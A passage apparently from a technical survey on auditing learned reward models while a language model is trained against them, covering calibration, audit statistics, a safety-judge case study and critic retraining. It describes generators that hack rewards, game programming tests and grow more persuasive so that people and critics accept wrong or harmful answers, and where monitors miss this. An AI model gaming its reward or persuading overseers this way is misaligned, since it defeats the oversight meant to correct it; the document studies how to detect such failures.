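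A second run used only the 1,758 problems on which the starting generator had solved at most three of eight attempts. This time the critic was overconfident. Its average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct, and ECE rose to 0.11. AUROC was still 0.89. At a threshold of 0.5, the critic accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones, which implies that only about 58% of the answers it accepted were correct. The reward in this run also included partial credit for sound early steps. The resulting generator scored 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with the answer key, but one run of each isn't enough to establish a difference.

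In both runs, the critic's errors were in the direction expected from the base rates. Of the answers used for the Platt fit, 36% were correct. In the first run the generator was very likely right more often than that, since even before training it succeeded in at least half its attempts on 69% of the problems. A critic adjusted to 36% should therefore give probabilities that are too low, as this one did. In the second run only 17% of the answers were correct, and the probabilities were too high. The fitted parameters ($a=1.04$, $b=-0.56$) are nearly identical to a pure base-rate correction from 50% to 36%, for which $b$ would be −0.58.

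Adjusting $b$ can also remove most of the calibration error. ECE is at least the distance between the average probability and the true share of good texts. On the hard problems that distance is $0.28-0.17=0.11$, which is the entire ECE. Agnihotri and Kapoor propose refitting on about a hundred labelled hard answers, though they had not yet tried it. In tests on other subjects, 100 new labels lowered ECE on programming answers from 0.142 to 0.090. But base rates don't affect AUROC, so its fall from 0.956 to 0.89 must have another cause. The critic was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, and a refit would not change that.

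The study is the best direct evidence that a critic's calibration can survive a changing generator, but it is narrow. A developer tested its own product on mathematics, with one run per condition, against answer keys rather than human judgement. The critic was also about fifteen times the size of the generator. The 100 steps of training were few, because the verifiers that Huang and colleagues saw exploited had held up for roughly 200 to 450 iterations beforehand.

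### What recalibration can and can't repair

Recalibration corrects the level of the probabilities, and therefore any decision that compares a probability with a fixed number. A developer who wants to accept only texts with at least a 90% chance of being good can use a Platt fit to find the right threshold, or to find that no score corresponds to a chance that high. Of the programming answers that FuturixAI's critic scored above 0.9 before any correction, only 74% were correct. A refit could assign that group a probability of about 0.74, and the developer could have a person review those answers, but the refit would not separate the right answers in the group from the wrong ones.

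As long as $a$ is positive, Platt scaling keeps every text in the same order, so best-of-n returns the same text before and after. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high or a low confidence rating to otherwise identical responses and found that reward models consistently preferred the high rating, whether the response was good or bad. Applying Platt scaling to the reward models' scores would leave this preference in place.

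Rare failures that get the top scores are the most dangerous case, because the corrected probabilities can look excellent. In the earlier example, 10% of the generator's outputs were good and 2% were of a flawed type that always got the top score. An increasing correction can't give the flawed texts a lower probability than the good ones, so at best it gives both 0.83, since ten of every twelve such texts are good. That probability is perfectly calibrated on the generator's ordinary output, but only 27% of the texts that best-of-64 selects are good.

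Histogram binning, a more flexible method that Guo and colleagues also describe, could in principle do better. It replaces the scores in each range with the share of good texts observed there, so it can give the top range a lower probability than the range below it. That requires enough labels in the top range to detect the problem, and a random sample may supply few or none when the flaw is rare. Labelling the texts that selection returns would find the flaw far sooner, and fitting to those labels would at least give the right probability for those texts.

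## Auditing the critic while the generator trains

An agreement figure or a Platt fit applies to one version of the generator, and training keeps producing new versions. To know whether the critic still works, a developer has to run several human audits during training. In each audit, people label a planned sample of the generator's current outputs, and the developer compares their labels with the critic's. The developer should complete the audit plan before training starts, including the result that will stop the run, because a bad result is easy to explain away once the reward is climbing.

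### When to audit and which outputs to draw

The developer should run the first audit before training, as a baseline, and can run the rest at a fixed interval of training steps. The interval has to be much shorter than the time a failure takes to develop. The earliest verifier failure that Huang and colleagues saw came after roughly 200 iterations, so auditing every 50 steps would have given three readings during training before it. The developer should add an audit after a large change in KL divergence, or after a jump in the critic's average score like the one that preceded a collapse in that study. The earlier examples showed that a small KL divergence is no reason to skip a scheduled audit.

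In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of language-model agents on 147 task environments and ran an audit every one to three days, covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions each time. They looked for large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer could earn it. They also reconstructed the work in the three best-scoring sessions from each environment and checked what it did. They confirmed every finding on the raw logs before acting. They had audited the environments before launch too, but they still made 305 fixes during the run, and many kinds of fault showed up in the agents' outputs before anyone found them in the code. Raw logs can settle whether a score assigned by a program was deserved, but checking a learned critic's verdict usually requires a human label.

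*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports similar audits throughout training, with confirmed reward hacking in less than 2% of the agents' attempts. That figure excludes any unconfirmed hacking, so how reassuring it is depends on how good the detection was.

Only a random sample estimates agreement on the generator's whole output. The developer also needs a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, because selecting for high scores also selects for the critic's errors, and a sample of newly rewarded outputs. These are responses the critic accepts on prompts where it rejected the response from the generator's previous version, and they are used to calculate the exploitation rate described earlier. The developer should keep the results from the three samples separate because errors are usually more common in the second and third.

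Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out where a single false accept does most harm. In the training method they studied, the generator writes $K$ responses to each prompt, and each response's influence on the update depends on how its reward compares with the rest of the group. If $k$ of them pass, each passing response has a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}.$$

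In a group of 16 responses, a passing response has a weight of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass, 0.97 if eight pass and 0.25 if fifteen pass. A false accept therefore moves the generator fifteen times as strongly when it is the only pass as when it is one of fifteen passes.

At the start of experiments on programming problems, about a quarter of the responses were gaming the tests. When Li and colleagues applied a stronger check to the groups with the fewest passes, gaming fell to nearly zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order instead, 36% to 52% of responses were still gaming the tests late in training, and the checks used about twice as many labels. These audits also penalised the responses they caught, so they affected training as well as measuring it. For an audit that only measures, the formula still supports oversampling responses that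 passed alone.

The developer should save outputs from every checkpoint, even those nobody labels at the time. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a developer who compares only the start and end of training can mistake the point where a shortcut becomes obvious for the point where it began. In its case studies, an automated investigator identified a candidate shortcut, then found checkpoints on either side of its appearance and narrowed the interval between them. If the shortcut grows steadily, repeatedly halving the interval locates its start among 32 saved checkpoints in five rounds.

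### Who labels, and what to compare

Several people should label each output independently and without seeing the critic's verdict, as in the earlier agreement measurement. During training, however, a generator can become better at convincing people as well as critics. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which generators trained on human feedback became more persuasive and led evaluators to accept wrong answers more often. When a generator becomes more convincing to both people and the critic, both accept more wrong answers, and measured agreement stays high.

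Labellers therefore need a way to check the content, such as a reference answer, a tool for running the code or enough time. An expert can recheck some of the outputs that every labeller passed. The developer can also mix texts from the baseline audit into each later audit. If the labels on those texts change, the labellers' standards have changed. This won't show whether newer outputs are persuading labellers to pass them, because the old texts have not become more persuasive.

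Each audit should report the same numbers: the critic's false accepts as a share of bad outputs and of all outputs, its false rejects, and the labellers' agreement with one another. If the developer also uses a reference judge, that judge should score the same texts so that people can check it too.

### How many labels one audit needs

For $n$ randomly chosen outputs and a true agreement of $A$, the 95% margin of error is about

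$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}.$$

With 400 labels and 90% agreement, the 95% margin of error is about 2.9 percentage points either way. Each label is the settled human verdict on one text, so with three labellers per text, 400 labels require 1,200 individual judgements.

Detecting a change takes more labels than the margin suggests, because both audits have sampling error. To detect a fall from $A_1$ to $A_2$ with 80% probability, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, each audit needs approximately

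$$n=\frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar A(1-\bar A)}+0.84\sqrt{A_1(1-A_1)+A_2(1-A_2)}\Big)^2}{(A_1-A_2)^2}$$

labels, where $\bar A$ is the average of the two. A fall from 90% to 80% takes about 200 labels per audit, and a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 690. An audit of 50 labels would detect only a disaster.

These figures assume that the texts are independent, but responses to the same prompt are not. If the critic's errors on responses to one prompt have a correlation of 0.5, then 400 labels from eight responses to each of 50 prompts carry about as much information as 89 independent labels. Drawing one response from each of 400 prompts is much better.

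### Looking more than once

Repeating an audit raises the chance of a false alarm. If the critic's reliability never changes and the developer runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned audits, giving each of the twenty a rate of 0.25%. Detecting the fall from 90% to 80% then takes about 380 labels per audit instead of 200.

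Testing a critic after every new label can cause frequent false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a team that monitors a judge by repeating a standard test on a rolling window as each new score arrives. On streams where nothing had changed, the test raised a false alarm 75% of the time for one dataset and 67% for another. On streams where something did change, 16 of 60 alarms for the first dataset and 10 of 60 for the second came before the change.

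An ordinary confidence interval has the same weakness. Each interval separately has a 95% chance of containing the true value, but the chance that at least one of them misses grows with every look. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) develop an alternative in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \ldots$, updated as labels arrive, with

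$$\Pr\big(A\in C_t\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge 0.95.$$

As *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains, the key difference is that "for every $t$" is inside the probability. The guarantee still holds if the developer checks the results whenever convenient, stops early or collects more labels.

A betting game shows how this is possible. Suppose the developer wants to test the claim that the critic agrees with people on at least 90% of outputs. A gambler starts with one coin, doubles the money whenever the critic and the human label disagree, and keeps eight ninths of it whenever they agree. If agreement is exactly 90%, the average multiplier is $0.1\times2+0.9\times\frac89=1$, so the game is fair. If agreement is higher, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality implies that, if the claim is true, the money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 coins. The developer can therefore check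 after every label and reject the claim if the money reaches 20 coins. If agreement has really fallen to 80%, rejection takes about 75 labels on average. The developer can build a confidence sequence by running a game against every possible value of $A$ and keeping the values that have not been rejected.

The price is a wider interval. Howard and colleagues give a formula that, for labels of 0 or 1, becomes

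$$\hat A_t\pm0.85\sqrt{\frac{\log\log(2t)+0.72\log(10.4/\alpha)}{t}},$$

with $\hat A_t$ the observed agreement after $t$ labels and $\alpha=0.05$ for 95% confidence. At 400 labels it gives a margin of 10 points, which is too wide to be much use. The formula is simple but loose, and it allows for the largest variance that such labels can have. A sequence tuned to 400 labels and to the variance at 90% agreement has a margin of roughly 4.6 points, compared with 2.9 for a single look. Howard and colleagues put the cost of a well-tuned sequence at less than double the ordinary width.

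Repeated checks are easier to handle at a single checkpoint, because the generator stays fixed while people label. Over a whole run, agreement changes, and a single long game is slow to detect a drop. After 400 labels at 90% agreement, the gambler typically has less than a millionth of a coin left, so if agreement then falls to 80%, the game needs about 400 more labels to raise an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) faced a version of this problem in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*. Their method limits false alarms even if the data keep drifting, but it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If agreement is 90% in eight equal audits and 70% in the next two, the running average is still 86%. They also describe a variant that starts a new test at each time step and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. For a training run with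 a known number of audits, the developer can start a new game at each audit and divide the 5% false-alarm limit equally among the games. With eight audits, each game must reach 160 coins instead of 20 to raise an alarm, and detecting a fall to 80% agreement takes about 120 labels on average.

### Fixing the stopping rule in advance

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should mean harm and not merely change, since a generator's text can shift a good deal without making the critic any less accurate. Their user chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ in advance, and the alarm sounds when

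$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon,$$

where $U_0$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before the shift and $L_t$ is a lower confidence bound on the error rate now. Using a bound on each side means that noise in the baseline can't easily set off the alarm.

This rule lets training continue until there is strong evidence of harm. A developer with more at stake might instead continue only while there is strong evidence that agreement is acceptable. Suppose the minimum is 80% and people agree with the critic on 84% of 200 outputs, giving a 95% interval of about 79% to 89%. The first rule lets the run continue, while the second stops it. When results are this unclear, it is often sensible to label more outputs from the same checkpoint, and confidence sequences stay valid even if the decision to add labels depends on the results so far.

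The plan below is an example for a run of 400 steps.

| Decision | Fixed before training |
|---|---|
| Schedule | One baseline audit, then one every 50 steps, with unscheduled audits taking the place of later ones |
| Random sample | 200 prompts, one current output each |
| Targeted samples | The 50 highest-scoring outputs and 50 newly accepted ones |
| Labels | Three people per output, with the critic's verdict hidden |
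| Pause for low agreement | The betting game against 90% agreement reaches 160 coins |
| Pause for errors at the top | People reject 12 or more of the 50 highest-scoring outputs |
| Unclear result | Agreement on the random sample is below 85% without an alarm: label 200 more outputs from the same checkpoint |

If agreement has fallen to 80%, the game reaches 160 coins within the first 200 labels more than four times in five. It isn't tuned for small falls and would usually miss a fall to 86%. If people normally reject 10% of top-scoring outputs, 12 or more rejections out of 50 would occur by chance in about one audit in 300. Pausing also requires that training not run far ahead of the labelling. If labels take two days to arrive, the developer needs to save a checkpoint at each audit so that training can return to it.

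Writing such rules down is unusual but feasible. Li and colleagues committed to a main measure and a decision rule for each comparison before starting its runs.

### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Nine audits with 200 human-labeled texts each require 1,800 human labels. A reference judge could label every output for far less, but its errors would carry over into the result. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of label. A model labels a large sample, people label a small one, and the small sample measures how far off the model's answer is.

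To apply it to an audit, let $Y$ be 1 if the critic's verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be 1 if the verdict matches the reference judge's. The judge scores $N$ outputs that no person has labelled, along with the $n$ outputs that people have. The estimated human agreement is

$$\hat A=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde f_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f_j-Y_j\big),$$

where the tilde marks the outputs without human labels. The 95% margin is

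$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ and $\sigma^2_f$ are the variances of $f-Y$ and $f$.

Suppose the reference judge agrees with the critic on 93% of 10,000 outputs. On another 400, the judge agrees with the critic on 376 (94%), but people agree with it on only 356 (89%). The judge's figure is 5 points too high on those 400, so the corrected estimate for the generator's output is $93-5=88\%$. If the judge and the people differ about the critic on 28 of the 400, the margin of error is 2.6 points, compared with 3.1 from the human labels alone. Adding the judge therefore makes the estimate as precise as one from about 560 human labels. The judge's figure alone would have had a margin of only half a point, despite being about 5 points too high.

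The estimate stays unbiased however poor the judge is, but a poor judge can make the margin wider than it would be with human labels alone. To prevent this, every $f$ in the formula can be multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, and that a suitable $\lambda$ makes the variance no larger than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) gives a way to choose the weight automatically. With the best weight and a very large $N$, the share of human labels saved is the square of the correlation between $f$ and $Y$, which is about a third in this example.

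*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a proof that this kind of correction saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which in an audit is the critic. If the judge makes exactly the critic's mistakes, $f$ is 1 on every text, the correlation vanishes and the judge saves no labels, though the estimate is still right.

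The basic method assumes that the two samples come from the same source. Human labels from the previous audit therefore can't correct the judge on the current generator's text, so each audit needs new labels.

Prediction-powered estimates also work with repeated looks. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) also use model judgements to choose which texts people label, favouring those whose human label is hard to predict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, their confidence sequence needed about 870 human labels to narrow to a margin of 5 points, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. If the developer looks only once, an ordinary interval from a random sample needs at most about 385 labels for that margin. So allowing looks at any time added more labels here than the model judgements saved.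 The method also assumes a fixed source of texts, which suits a single checkpoint but not a whole run.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) allows the source to change. It uses prediction-powered estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule. The method requires some human labels in every round but makes no assumption about the quality of the model's labels. It keeps the rule's running average, so it still takes time to detect a late fall in agreement.

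### When the reference judge changes

A reference judge is often a commercial model that its provider can update without notice. If that happens during a run, the reference scores can change even if the generator and the critic have not. Li proposes having the judge rescore a fixed set of human-labeled texts, called anchors, at regular intervals. The generator cannot affect these scores, so any change in them must come from the judge.

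With 200 anchors and one rescored after every five new items, this method detected a real version change in all 60 simulated runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. It raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs that had no change. With 50 anchors rescored a quarter as often, it detected the same change in only 4 of 60 runs.

The anchors reveal that a judge has changed, but only new human labels can show that an unchanged judge has begun to fail on the generator's new text.

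### A safety judge checked in four stages

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, ran most of these checks on a single commercial critic, Jev. It reads a prompt and a response and returns the probability that the response is harmful, without writing any text. The verdict's confidence is the larger of that probability and its complement. Developers commonly trust confident verdicts and send only uncertain ones to a stronger judge. Harmful text that the critic confidently labels safe therefore never reaches the stronger judge, and the study calls each such case a confident miss.

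In the first stage, before training, the researchers fixed the question they would ask the critic and the confidence threshold. They chose 0.93, the lowest threshold at which the critic's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled examples. This threshold is rough because the set is so small. When the provider released a new version of the critic, one or two examples would have moved the threshold to 0.86 under the same rule, but the researchers kept 0.93.

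In the second stage, they compared the critic with human labels on existing responses. The critic confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%). It never confidently flagged a harmless one, so all of its confident errors were false accepts, which training tends to make more common. The new version confidently passed 29 of the same 267. Rescoring all 4,324 of the study's offline examples cost 14 cents, so there is little reason to skip this stage after an update.

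The third stage is training. The generators were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each run lasted 300 steps, and at each step the generator wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. About 40% of the prompts asked for something harmful. In the basic condition, the reward on those prompts was the critic's probability that the response was harmless. Two reference judges, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored the outputs but did not contribute to the reward.

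Lee and colleagues tracked two quantities on the harmful prompts. The share is the fraction of harmful responses that the critic confidently passes. The amount is the fraction of all responses that are harmful and confidently passed. The amount equals the share multiplied by the overall rate of harmful responses, so the two can move in opposite directions. The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for four runs with Llama, using Qwen3Guard to label responses as harmful.

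| Reward | Harmful responses | Share confidently passed | Amount confidently passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Probability, main run | 10.3% → 3.0% | 14.3% → 18.1% | 1.48% → 0.54% |
| Probability, repeat | 13.9% → 4.0% | 12.5% → 32.1% | 1.74% → 1.30% |
| Yes or no, first run | 17.1% → 16.5% | 14.1% → 23.9% | 2.41% → 3.93% |
| Yes or no, repeat | 19.5% → 12.4% | 10.3% → 30.2% | 2.00% → 3.74% |

In the main run, the amount of harm that the critic confidently passed fell by 64%. Its share of all harm rose because the rest fell by 72%. A developer who watched only the share would have wrongly concluded that the generator was learning to exploit the critic. The amount fell in all 11 runs that used the critic's probability as reward, and significantly in seven.

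Next, the researchers kept the critic and changed only the form of the reward, giving 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The amount then rose by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. In the repeat, harmful responses became less common overall, but those the critic confidently passed nearly doubled. An ordinary benchmark would not have shown this, since both generators complied with about 16% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, down from 29% before training.

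The researchers suggest that the training signal explains the finding. Under the yes-or-no reward, 92% of the groups of eight responses to harmful prompts received identical rewards, so the generator learned nothing from them. The signal from the remaining groups was several times as large as under the probability reward. The study doesn't establish that this is the cause, and it tried the yes-or-no reward on only one generator. The finding doesn't contradict the result derived earlier, that an accept-or-reject reward leaves the mix of accepted texts unchanged, because that result holds only at the exact optimum of training.

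At this stage, a run passes if the whole 95% interval for the change in amount is below zero and fails if the whole interval is above zero. It goes to the fourth stage, a human audit, if the interval includes zero or if there is a significant rise under the second reference judge. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling whole prompts, because the eight responses to a prompt are not independent.

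The second reference judge was useful when the researchers replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open critic, because the two judges disagreed. The share of outputs flagged by Qwen3Guard stayed flat in both runs, while the share flagged by gpt-oss rose in both, significantly so in one (from 0.95% to 2.01%). No person labelled those outputs, so it is unclear which judge was right.

The researchers set only the rule for the confidence threshold in advance. They based the other rules on the same results that those rules then sorted into passes and failures, so the study shows how the procedure works but doesn't test how often it gives the right answer.

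### Errors that critics and reference judges share

The third stage depends on the reference judges, and models often make the same mistakes. In the offline test, the critic Llama-Guard-3 confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses when allowed to abstain on as many uncertain cases as Jev. It missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev missed, or 5.6% of all harmful responses. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3 of those 30, or about 1% of the total. Adding Llama-Guard-3 would therefore have halved the misses instead of removing nine tenths of them.

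For the human audit, two people labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two runs, neither of them the main run, that used the probability reward and a stronger KL penalty. The most informative group was 60 responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for eight of them (13.3%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 23.3%). The main-run figures count only responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe, and people judged two of the 18 such responses in the audit harmful. Qwen3Guard, the reference judge, therefore overstated the amount of passed harm seven- to ninefold.

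A reference judge that overstates the level may still show the direction of change correctly. The fall from 1.48% to 0.54% would be an illusion only if the fraction of these flags that people would confirm had nearly tripled during training. The rises under the yes-or-no reward would be illusions only if that fraction had fallen by about 40% to 50%. The audit can't rule out either possibility because it covers only the end of training and none of the four runs in the table.

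People would have struggled to measure the fall from 1.48% to 0.54% by labeling random samples. A sample of 400 would contain about six cases before the fall and two after it, and detecting the difference reliably would take about 1,800 labels in each period. When events are this rare, it is hard to avoid using a reference judge to find candidates for people to read.

The judges also missed harm that people saw. By the final labels, there were ten confident misses across the whole audit. GPT-4o-mini, the stronger judge the study used for uncertain verdicts, caught none of them. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, both caught the same one and missed the other nine. Among responses on which Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o-mini caught 7 of the 9 that people judged harmful, so its failures were concentrated where Jev was confident. With only ten cases, though, one catch is compatible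 with a true catch rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

The labels are a bigger problem. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.21, and they never both called one of these ten responses harmful. When they disagreed, the researchers used the label from the annotator they had designated to settle disagreements. Among the 60 flagged responses, the harmful share is 13.3% by that final label, 33.3% if either annotator's vote is enough, and zero if both must agree. The judges may share a blind spot, or their verdicts may match the other annotator's on cases that people also find unclear.

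A better test would use more annotators and report the judges' misses separately for responses that every annotator calls harmful. It would also include more text that no model has flagged. In this audit, people found two harmful responses among the 98 that both Jev and Qwen3Guard had labeled safe. After reweighting, harmful responses make up only 0.1% of that group, but if the group is nine tenths of the output, it contains about as many of them as the group that Jev confidently labeled safe and Qwen3Guard labeled unsafe.

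## What to change when an audit finds a gap

When an audit pauses training, the developer has a set of texts on which the critic and people disagree. Those texts usually show the cause of the disagreement, which the developer needs to know because a fix for one cause can be useless for another.

The developer should first compare the critic's error rates with those in the baseline audit. If both error rates are the same and only the base rate has changed, a new threshold or a fresh Platt fit is enough, and retraining would waste labels.

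If an error rate has risen, the developer should read the errors and check their scores. If the errors occur at all score levels and mostly on text that is rare in the critic's training data, such as longer answers or a new subject, the critic is probably failing because the text is unfamiliar. The developer should then collect fresh labels and retrain the critic. If the errors are false accepts that resemble one another, get top scores and have multiplied since the last audit, the model being trained against the critic is probably exploiting it. The developer should stop training that model, return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, and change the critic or the form of the reward before resuming.

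If a program can check the answers, it can replace the learned critic. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that such checkers need problems with accessible answers, and that many judge only the final result. A critic that scores each step gives more feedback, but they warn that it can suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, possibly because it has too few step labels. Sometimes a smaller change helps. In the safety study described earlier, harmful text that the critic confidently passed became more common under a yes-or-no reward and less common when the same critic returned its probability.

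### Retraining on the generator's current outputs

Fresh labels put the kind of text the critic now has to judge into its training data. A round of retraining goes like this:

1. Stop training and choose new prompts. Assign each prompt to training or testing before anyone labels a response, so that no prompt ends up in both.
2. Sample responses from the current generator and from several earlier checkpoints. Reinforcement learning narrows a generator's range, so a single checkpoint may supply many near-copies.
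3. Have people label the responses. The training part can include extra high-scoring responses, but the test part should be a random sample.
4. Add the new labels to the old ones and train a new critic from the same pretrained model as before.
5. Set the threshold and the calibration on labels that the critic did not train on, then compare the old and new critics on the test part.
6. Restart the generator from the starting model or from a checkpoint that predates the fault, and run a new baseline audit.

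Developers often repeat this many times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as an ongoing process in which developers keep updating preference data, evaluation prompts and reward models. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop as inefficient because it relies on the generator's own randomness to produce informative responses. The method in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) uses the generator's internal states to update the reward model at every training step, which is far too often for people to label each batch.

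The best evidence with human labellers comes from Anthropic's 2022 work on chat assistants. The researchers deployed new generators to crowdworkers about once a week for five weeks and collected 22,000 comparisons. To test whether the extra data alone explained the improvement, they trained two critics on datasets of equal size. One dataset contained about 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses. The other was split equally between comparisons of the original model's responses, of responses selected by best-of-n, and of responses from trained generators. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the generator trained against the second critic, so the source of the labelled text mattered as well as the amount.

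*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tracked the gap between the critic's score and the true score over four rounds. In each round, the latest generator wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people. The critics had 70 million parameters and the generator had 410 million. In the first round, the true score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and slight over-optimization remained after the fourth in every variant tested.

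Training each new critic on the labels from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage came from having more labels, since by the fourth round that critic had four times as many as one trained only on the latest batch. But the critic trained only on the latest batch also did much better than the first-round critic, which had the same number of labels.

Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of critic scores and true scores, the mismatch grew again at high KL divergence in every round.

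An older formula predicts a similar plateau. If a developer divides a fixed amount of optimization into $k$ rounds with a fresh critic for each, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* puts the gain in true score at

$$\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\,\log k,$$

where $d$ is the square root of the total KL divergence and $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is a fitted constant, unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}d$, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. Extra rounds don't recover what the developer loses to random error in the scores, the winner's curse. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas the most reliable variant in the four-round study restarted the generator every time.

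Restarting matters because an over-optimized generator is hard to repair, even with a better critic. When Wolf and colleagues carried each round's generator into the next, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Moving the generator partway back towards the previous round's starting point before continuing helped on average, but it did not rescue the worst runs. A developer who finds exploitation late should therefore expect to discard some training.

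### Reweighting the labels a developer already has

Fresh labels are slow and expensive. Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct the critic using only the original ones.

More labels on the old text cannot remove some errors. Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but a critic can learn only a straight-line relation between length and quality. The starting generator writes mostly answers of 50 to 200 words, so the best-fitting line slopes upwards, and a million more comparisons would only measure that slope more precisely. Once the generator writes 300-word answers, the critic still rewards it for making them longer. A downward slope would fit these answers better, and the critic could represent one, but the few long answers in its data have almost no influence on the fit.

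In general, let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the critic's average loss on pairs of responses from generator $\pi$. With unlimited labels on the starting generator $\pi_0$, training finds the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\pi_0}$. The best parameters for the current generator, $\theta^*$, minimise $L_{\pi_t}$ instead, so by definition

$$L_{\pi_t}(\theta^\circ)\ \ge\ L_{\pi_t}(\theta^*).$$

If some setting of the critic matched human preferences exactly, that setting would be best for both generators, and the two sides would be equal. If no setting does, which statisticians call misspecification, the two sides generally differ no matter how many old labels there are.

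Importance weighting makes the old pairs count as often as the current generator would produce them. For a prompt $x$ with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$, the weight is

$$w=\frac{\pi_t(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_t(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_0(y_r\mid x)}.$$

The prompt's probability cancels in the weight $w$. The probability of the labeller's choice also cancels, because people would judge the same pair the same way whichever generator wrote it. The developer multiplies each pair's loss by $w$ and refits the critic.

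For example, suppose the old generator wrote long answers 20% of the time, the current one writes them 60% of the time, and nothing else has changed. A long answer gets a weight of $0.6/0.2=3$ and a short one $0.4/0.8=0.5$. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights.

| Pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share after weighting | Critic's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both short | 64% | 0.25 | 16% | 90% |
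| One of each | 32% | 1.5 | 48% | 80% |
| Both long | 4% | 9 | 36% | 50% |

The critic's accuracy is 85% on the old pairs and 71% after weighting, so here the old labels are enough to estimate its current accuracy. In a refit, the pairs of long answers have nine times as much influence as before. Weighting reduces precision, though. 1,000 of these pairs are about as informative as 250 equally weighted ones, by the common measure $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$.

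Suppose the old generator wrote long answers only 1% of the time and the current one writes them 90% of the time. Pairs of long answers make up 81% of the pairs the critic now judges, but 1,000 old pairs have a 90% chance of containing none. If they contain one, its weight is 8,100, about 98% of the total weight, so the refit depends almost entirely on one labeller's choice. Based on the expected weights, the 1,000 pairs are worth less than one ordinary pair.

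Real text makes this worse, because a response's probability is a product over its tokens. If every token in a 100-token response becomes 5% more probable, the response's weight is about 130, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted critic's excess loss on current text is at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

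$W$ is the largest possible weight, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $C$ is the largest possible loss. $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is a measure of the critic's flexibility, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. If $W$ rises tenfold, keeping the second term constant requires a hundred times as many labels.

In practice they therefore replaced the old probability in the denominator with a mixture of 90% old and 10% current, then flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001. The mixture caps the weight at 10 before flattening and at 1.002 afterwards. A pair that has become $e^{100}$ times less probable still keeps about 90% of its weight, so this correction is much weaker than the full one that the theory describes.

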